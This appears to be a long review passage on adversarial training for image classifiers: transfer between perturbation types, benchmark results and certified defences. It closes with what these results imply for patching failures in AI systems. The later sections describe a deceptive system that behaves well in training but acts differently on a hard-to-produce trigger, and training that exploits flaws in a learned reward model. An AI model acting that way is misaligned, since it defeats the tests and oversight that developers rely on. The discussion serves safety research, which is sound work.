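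With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the weak features of an example labelled +1 add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 2η = 0.04 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02, but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak ones by at most 2.

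| Classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

No classifier can be robust to both the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker takes an example labelled +1 and reverses its weak features, so that they point to −1 while the strong feature still points to +1. The ℓ1 attacker can make the same kind of example from one labelled −1 by reversing its strong feature. The two attacked examples have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and on average it can do no better than one that always gives the same answer.

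A similar proof covers ℓ∞ changes and small shifts of the image. If the features form a grid, a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 places. The shift can therefore hide this feature among the weak ones from a classifier that relies on it. If the classifier instead ignores all 49 places, it has only weak features left, which the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

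### Training on several sets at once

The results on photographs are less extreme than those from the model. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an ℓ1 limit of 2,000/255, or both. The ℓ1 limit allows 2,000 levels of change in total, enough to alter eight of an image's 3,072 values by 250 levels each, or all of them by about 0.65. To train against both types of attack, they attacked each image both ways and kept the version with the higher loss.

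| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Better attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carries over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Overlap between the two sets of allowed changes can't explain this, because the ℓ1 set includes every change of up to 0.65 levels per value, while the ℓ∞ attacker can change each value by up to four levels. The ℓ1-trained network must therefore have learned something more general than resistance to the changes in its training set.

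A network trained on both attacks is four to five points less accurate against each than one trained on that attack alone. Its two robust accuracies still add up to 128%, above the model's limit of 100%, so robustness to one attack does not rule out robustness to the other on CIFAR-10. The network also tends to fail on the same images under both attacks. It withstands both on 61.1% of images, compared with the roughly 41% expected if the failures were independent. Some images seem hard to classify robustly whatever the attack.

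The jointly trained networks reached 100% training accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that training on several perturbation sets widens the robust generalization gap. They suggest that these networks memorize more because they can't learn features that resist both attacks.

Rotations and shifts are further from ℓ∞ changes. When the attacker could rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, an ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one about 9%. A network trained only on rotations and shifts was not robust to ℓ∞ changes. Joint training again worked fairly well, with 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either kind of change for each image. But an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change reduced accuracy to 56.0%, so training on both kinds of change one at a time does not fully prepare a network for mixtures of them.

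### Warps, snow and other distortions

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One type was elastic deformation, which warps the image by shifting its pixels slightly and smoothly. Training on strong elastic attacks raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types. Compared with training on ℓ∞ attacks, training on ℓ2 attacks gave slightly less robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but more to all the other types.

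In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, revised 2023), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a larger set of attacks from visual effects. Their snow attack, for example, uses PGD to adjust the intensity of individual snowflakes until the classifier fails. Their benchmark averages accuracy over eight such attacks, none of which the network may train on. They also ran a study to check that people could still recognize the attacked images.

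| ImageNet network | Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

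Adversarial training helps a ResNet-50 against attacks it has never seen, but it recovers far less accuracy against them than under the ℓ∞ attack. The benefit also varies widely between attacks. The ConvNeXt-base keeps 47.9% accuracy when the attacker overlays a wood-grain pattern, but 2.5% with coloured polygons. The advantage of ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training in this table comes entirely from one attack, which changes the image in the compressed form used by JPEG files. Without that attack, the two ResNet-50s average 10.2% and 10.4%.

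DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest average. Good general features may therefore protect against unforeseen attacks about as well as adversarial training, though DINOv2 is also a larger network than the others here. The two approaches can be partly combined. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar patterns. This raised average accuracy under unforeseen attacks from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

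An earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* scored each network relative to networks trained on the attack being tested. Training on ℓ2 attacks raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7. It helped against elastic, snow and striped-noise attacks, which look nothing like ℓ2 changes, but not against fog. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together raised the average to only 50.9 and took twice the computation.

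In the earlier version, robustness to both ℓ∞ and unforeseen attacks improved as the ℓ∞ training limit rose to 4/255. From 8/255 upwards, the ℓ∞ score kept rising while the average over the other attacks fell. With the attacks in the 2023 version, accuracy on unforeseen attacks was still rising at 8/255, so the turning point depends on which attacks are in the test.

### Average and worst-case scores

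Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack. The best network's average score was 67.76%, or about two-thirds of the accuracy that specialized training gives.

The best worst-case accuracy in the comparison was 3.30%, so every network had at least one attack that reduced its accuracy to that level or lower. Random guessing would give 10%. Elastic deformations and another attack that shifts pixels were generally the hardest to resist.

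Training choices that raise a network's average score across attacks do not necessarily raise its worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained networks on image changes limited by a measure of visual similarity, adding a million generated images raised the average score but barely affected the worst-case one. Training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-case one, because the networks became less robust to elastic attacks. Larger ResNets generally had lower average and worst-case scores than smaller ones, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the larger networks overfit to the type of attack used in training. On the standard leaderboard, by contrast, most of the progress had come from more data and larger networks.

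Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten networks from that leaderboard under several norms. Averaged over the ten, accuracy under the most damaging norm was 23.5 points below accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage. The average over all norms was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ figure. (The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results put that gap at 11.2.)

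The ten networks average 63.6% on the leaderboard, so a loss of 23.5 points would leave them with about 40%. Tramèr and Boneh saw a much larger drop in 2019, when an ℓ∞-trained network fell from 71.0% to 16.4%. The size of the drop depends on the limit chosen for each norm, so this difference does not show that newer networks transfer better. Talluri also used only one ℓ1 attack, and a stronger search might find more failures.

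### Classes left out of training

Robustness can also fail to carry over to new kinds of object, even when the attack stays the same. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it can recognize objects it was never specifically trained to label. Adversarial prompt tuning leaves CLIP unchanged, replaces the words around the class name with adjustable numbers, and tunes those numbers on attacked images.

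Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, used PGD at 4/255 to tune CLIP in this way on some of the classes in Caltech101, a set of object photographs. (This is not the group that combined self-distillation with weight averaging.) Throughout training, the loss under attack fell or stayed level on new images of the training classes. On the classes left out of training, it rose steadily, as did the gap between it and the loss on unaltered images. This differs from ordinary robust overfitting, which appears even on new images of the training classes.

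They attribute this to the prompt learning shortcuts, patterns that withstand attack on the training classes but mean something else for other classes. In their two-feature illustration, training examples of one class lie around (1.5, 3.0) and those of the other around (−1.5, −3.0). The second feature separates the classes by twice as much, so it is harder to attack and the classifier relies on it more. For the new classes, the first feature keeps its meaning but the second is reversed, so a positive example lies around (1.5, −3.0). A classifier with weights of 1.5 and 3.0 gives it a score of 1.5 × 1.5 − 3.0 × 3.0 = −6.75, which is on the wrong side of zero. In their simulation, robust accuracy on the new classes was 0%.

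Real shortcuts are unlikely to reverse so neatly, and tuning a few prompt vectors is far more limited than training a whole network. But Chen and colleagues built a remedy on this idea, and it improved robustness on unseen classes. They train extra "decoy" prompts to pick up the shortcuts and penalize the main prompt for pointing in the same direction as the decoys. This pushes the main prompt towards features that the training classes share with other classes.

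## 2018 to 2026: what the results imply for patching found failures

Patching a system means training it on failures already found. Covering the attack set means being right on every input an attacker could choose, including inputs nobody has tried. In ordinary software, correcting a faulty line of code fixes that line for every input that reaches it. Training a neural network on a failed example slightly changes millions of parameters, and nobody can predict which other inputs the change will fix. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) write in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that machine learning systems "cannot become error-free with short code patches". They add that training and testing a system on specific cases does little to make its coverage complete.

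Adversarial training on images is probably the most closely measured attempt to go from patching the failures that have been found to covering those that haven't, so people who worry about much more powerful AI systems often cite its results.

### What adversarial training covers

Adversarial training comes close to making a network robust to new perturbations of its training images. Dong and colleagues' TRADES network resisted newly computed attacks on almost all its training images, so it must have learned more than how to handle the specific failures found during training. However, they tested it only with PGD attacks.

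Robust accuracy on new images under the same perturbation set is much lower, at 37.47% under PGD for that network and about 75% under AutoAttack for the best networks.

Accuracy is usually even lower against types of perturbation not used in training. For example, the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network fell from 71.0% to 16.4% under an ℓ1 attack.

Adversarial training therefore generalizes well from one attack on an image to other attacks of the same kind on that image, but much less well to other images. If other AI systems behave similarly, training a system on its failures in one situation may fix its behavior in nearly every variation of that situation but still leave it vulnerable in many new ones.

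### The argument from the best case

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, gave a talk to alignment researchers in 2024 called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.) Carlini described image robustness as a cautionary tale, because researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers about a problem that looks simple and made limited progress. The argument is that image classifiers are close to a best case for adversarial training, for five reasons:

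1. Researchers can write down the perturbation set exactly. A program can check at once whether a change stays within 8/255.
2. Failures are cheap to find. The gradients that make a network trainable also show an attacker which way to change the image. Carlini contrasts this with a compiled computer program, where people have to look for the bugs one by one.
3. The right answer is known. An attacked picture of a frog keeps the label "frog", so nobody has to judge each failure.
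4. The network gets fresh failures at every step. A standard run on CIFAR-10 uses 10 million attacked images, each computed against the network's current parameters.
5. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so the network does not have to cope with unfamiliar kinds of picture.

Even so, the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, so an attacker can fool even the best network on about a quarter of the test images. If patching the failures already found does not fix the rest under these conditions, there is little reason to assume that it will in a system that lacks these conditions.

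Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models lack most of them. The table compares their account of language models with the CIFAR-10 problem.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel value by up to 8/255 | Write any text, and in some cases retrain the model |
| How to find failures | Follow the gradient for a few steps | Search over words, where gradients help much less |
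| How to recognize a failure | Compare the answer with the label | Ask a person or another model whether the answer is harmful |
| How to test on new data | Use a separate test set | No clean test set, because the training text covers much of the internet |

At that time, people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated searches did. A defender who trains on such attacks trains mostly on known ones. The model that judges the answers may also be vulnerable to attack, or miss the same failures as the defence it is supposed to test.

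Rando and colleagues call robustness to small image changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. They conclude that if researchers cannot solve carefully defined problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. They still recommend working on the carefully defined problems, because researchers can at least measure their progress on them.

### How reliable a high-stakes system would have to be

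Suppose a system makes a million decisions and a single failure would be a catastrophe. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% requires a failure rate of no more than about one in 100 million decisions. A failure rate of 25% is about 25 million times too high.

The 25% error rate in this comparison applies only when an attacker is present. The same networks get about 4% to 6% of unaltered images wrong, so they would miss the target by a huge margin even without an attacker. CIFAR-10 classifiers therefore can't show how adversarial training would perform on a task that a network otherwise does almost perfectly. They do show how much an attack increases the error rate, which rises about sixfold, from 4.2% to 25.0%, for the vision transformer with 74.97% robust accuracy.

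*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a network has to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other in a high-dimensional space, a point lies on. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the network failed on fewer than one random point in 100 million. This is possible because, in so many dimensions, a region can contain almost none of the points and still lie close to nearly all of them.

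Random testing would be very unlikely to expose such a network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack M. Davis, describes a network from the same experiment that made no errors on 10 million random points, even though its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length.

The spheres are artificial, and Gilmer and colleagues say that nobody has shown the same tight link for photographs between how rare errors are and how close they are to ordinary inputs. But the experiment shows that a model can fail very rarely on ordinary inputs and still have failures that an attacker finds easily.

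### When patching is enough

Gilmer and colleagues also explain that patching can work if the attacker has to choose a method before the defender trains the system, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished system and search for whatever the training missed. In robustness tests such as AutoAttack, the defender goes first.

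Spam filtering is a repeated game in which spammers and defenders adapt to each other. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter designed to resist deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using at the time. A determined spammer could still get past it, but one unwanted email does little harm and the filter's owner can retrain it. Patching is a reasonable policy when each failure does little harm and the defender can respond, but it offers much less protection when the first serious failure can't be undone.

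Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that most research on robust classifiers assumes unrealistic rules. These rules give the attacker a random image and allow only slight changes to it. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, since the viewers won't mind.

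They tested Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network under looser rules that required only that people could still read the digit. An attack that changed only the background pixels reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, typically needed only six tries to fool the network and used no knowledge of the network's parameters.

An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works better against networks that lost clean accuracy in becoming more robust. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy, so this attack would succeed after about 16 images on average. Against the best ordinary classifier, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, it would take about 200.

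Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others about what such errors mean for security, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and use them repeatedly. FGSM produces only one altered version of each image, a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet most undefended networks misclassify it. Goodfellow suggests choosing between clean and robust accuracy by estimating how often attacks will happen. In one comparison, a robust network was better than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

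These criticisms weaken the link between CIFAR-10 scores and practical security, but not the argument from the best case, which depends on the ℓ∞ problem being easier than the one real attackers pose. Carlini acknowledges that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, as in a well-known adversarial example, and treats the problem as a sign of how networks learn.

### Failures that no search can produce

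*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops Paul Christiano's proposal to use adversarial training against rare but disastrous behaviour. Hubinger and Christiano distinguish good performance from acceptable behaviour. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are acceptable, but deceiving the operators might not be. Christiano hopes that a system can perform well on average and always behave acceptably, and that requiring acceptable behaviour does not make a hard task much harder. An adversary would search for inputs on which the system behaves unacceptably, and training would penalize that behaviour.

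Hubinger first considers how much protection a clean training record gives. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in all m training steps, its failures are independent, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in n later uses is then

n / (m + n + 1)

After a billion acceptable training steps, the risk of failure is about 0.1% over a million uses, but about 50% over a billion. The record is reassuring only if the system has far more training steps than uses. The risk of disaster is lower if it takes several failures to cause one. But the calculation assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in training, which is hard to guarantee.

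A deceptive system, one that behaves well in training so that it can act differently later, could defeat even a very long search for failures. Hubinger gives an example from Christiano in which a system behaves acceptably unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number. Nobody had published those factors when Hubinger wrote. The system could check them with one multiplication, but an adversary could not produce the input without first factoring the number. The same method works with any condition that is easier to check than to create.

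Christiano's suggested remedy is to let the adversary describe an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing it. An overseer would then use tools that examine the system's internal workings to estimate how the system would behave on inputs that fit the description. Because the overseer can't observe this behaviour, the proposal depends on much better tools for understanding neural networks.

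Image classifiers don't have this problem, because a program can write down and test any permitted change to an image, even though it can't test all of them. Classifiers still fail on new images, but the attacker could construct any of the failing inputs. Complete success on CIFAR-10 would therefore not have shown that adversarial training can find the failures that worry Hubinger.

### AI systems trained against other AI systems

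These results can matter even when no one computes the worst possible input, as in most uses of AI, because training can itself put a system under attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, explains how this can happen. Many plans for training an advanced AI system rely on a second, helper system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the helper learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and training pushes the main system towards answers that the helper rates highly. If the helper mistakenly rates some bad answers highly, training will tend to find them, much as PGD finds changes that raise a classifier's loss.

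Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about learned reward functions and recommend testing them regularly for loopholes. They also urge researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks the defender does not know about beforehand.

The risk depends on how strongly training rewards the main system for fooling the helper. Gleave and colleagues rate it high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but low to medium for training a system to imitate people, because imitation training does little to reward exploits. They worry less about flaws in the main system, as long as its goals are sound.

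Gleave and colleagues define robustness as solved once nobody can exploit AI systems in practice to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since it would allow an attacker to trick a system into giving away 10% more in a trade. In March 2023 they put the chance of meeting it before AI transforms society at 20%, only afterwards at 45%, and never at 35%. These are personal judgments, and a score of 75% on CIFAR-10 can't confirm them, because most mistakes about small photographs have nothing to do with catastrophe. Gleave and colleagues are most hopeful about fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved are vulnerable.

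Experiments outside image classification also show that adversarial training can patch known failures and still leave others. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues adversarially trained a text classifier, which doubled the time that people with a search tool needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes, but people could still find them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a superhuman Go program against nine successive opponents. The program then beat nearly all the attacks it had trained on, but lost 81% of games to a new opponent trained with less than 5% as much compute.

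### Whether more data and larger networks could be enough

The remaining failures might occur simply because the networks are still too small and have seen too little data. Davis's essay quotes a 2018 exchange on this question between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "squiggles" in what a network learns, meaning inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong response. He thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that being right on every perturbation takes a larger network and more data than being right on most, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

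Results since then favour Christiano on the direction of progress. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% to about 75%, with much of the gain coming from additional images and larger networks. But the results seem to favour Yudkowsky on how much compute further progress requires, because the scaling law predicts that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take roughly a billion times more. A better method could change that estimate, so the results don't clearly favour either prediction overall.

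Davis is cautiously optimistic, mainly because Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that images made to fool robust networks also changed what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. This suggests that the networks learned to rely on features that people use, which is more than one would expect patching to achieve.

Some of the remaining errors are on invalid images, but even without those, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network fails on about a fifth of the test images.

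A reader of Davis's essay suggested that adversarial training only patches symptoms, by making the network rely less on certain features. Gaziv and colleagues' results are evidence against the strongest version of that view, but the poor transfer of robustness to other kinds of attack supports the view.

### How severe the test is

In the standard test, the attacker knows every parameter and may change every pixel. Carlini concedes that researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be practical to defend a system whose parameters are secret against attackers who can query it only a few times. Gilmer and colleagues add that a social media site could ban a user after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture.

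Keeping a model's details secret gives limited protection. The line attack on MNIST needed no inside knowledge, and training the Go opponent required many queries but no access to the program's parameters. A main system trained against a helper also gets an enormous number of attempts, and no one blocks it for making them.

Carlini gives another reason to use a severe test, which is that if a determined attacker can't make a system fail, it is very unlikely to fail by chance. But an attacker's success is a poor guide to how often accidents will happen, because random changes to an image are far less harmful than calculated ones of the same size. The 25% failure rate is therefore relevant where a person or a training process is searching for failures, but would greatly overstate the risk of accidents elsewhere.

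### Provable defences

Provable defences are measured by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no change in the attack set can make the answer wrong. Accuracy under AutoAttack can therefore never be lower, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. One approach limits how quickly a network's scores can change. If the top score's lead over the next can shrink by at most 1 for each unit of ℓ2 change, then with a lead of 0.5, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), networks of this type have the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to a billion parameters, but in its comparison without generated images, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit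 of 108/255 was 49.0%, from an older network with only 71.6% clean accuracy. *LipNeXt* attributes its own lower score there to robust overfitting. Generated images help here too, by up to eight points according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Another approach is to improve the verifier, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 61.5% for one small CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ2 limit. These figures are well below the best results under attack, but a stronger attack can't lower them. A proof still needs exact definitions of the attack set and of a wrong answer, and people lack these for language models.

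### Which steps of the inference hold

There is strong evidence that patching the failures found in image classifiers has not protected them against the rest. The evidence comes from many kinds of network, and researchers had powerful incentives to find an exception. It applies only to the methods and amounts of compute they have tried, and does not prove that a robust classifier cannot be built.

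We can also safely infer that a system's success against the failures it has trained on is poor evidence of success against others. Catastrophic overfitting is the extreme case. A developer who reports that an AI system no longer fails on any known attack has therefore not shown how it will respond to a new one. Rando and colleagues similarly accept that there may have been progress in making models harder to attack on average, but they see very little in making them safe in the worst case.

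The claim that other AI systems face a harder version of the problem is less secure. It is well supported for defining the attack set, finding failures and judging answers, but Carlini acknowledged that text might be easier to defend in one respect. An attacker can have a million continuous values to adjust in an image, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini was more concerned that nobody would know whether a text defence had worked, whereas for an image defence Carlini expected to be able to tell within two days.

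These results leave open whether adversarial training can prevent catastrophic acts. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose correctly among ten labels for every image, including images near the boundary between two classes. A safer AI system might only have to avoid a small set of actions, and could refuse in uncertain cases. Rando and colleagues discuss a version of this argument. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" but never label a cat that way, whereas a language model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context. They respond that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never" hard to define and test.

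That answer shows that the narrower task is difficult, but not that it is as difficult as classifying every image correctly. Standard CIFAR-10 tests can't show whether it is, because they count all mistakes equally and give no credit for declining to answer. A more relevant test would specify a few errors the network must never make, let it abstain, and measure how often an attacker could still cause one of those errors on new images.
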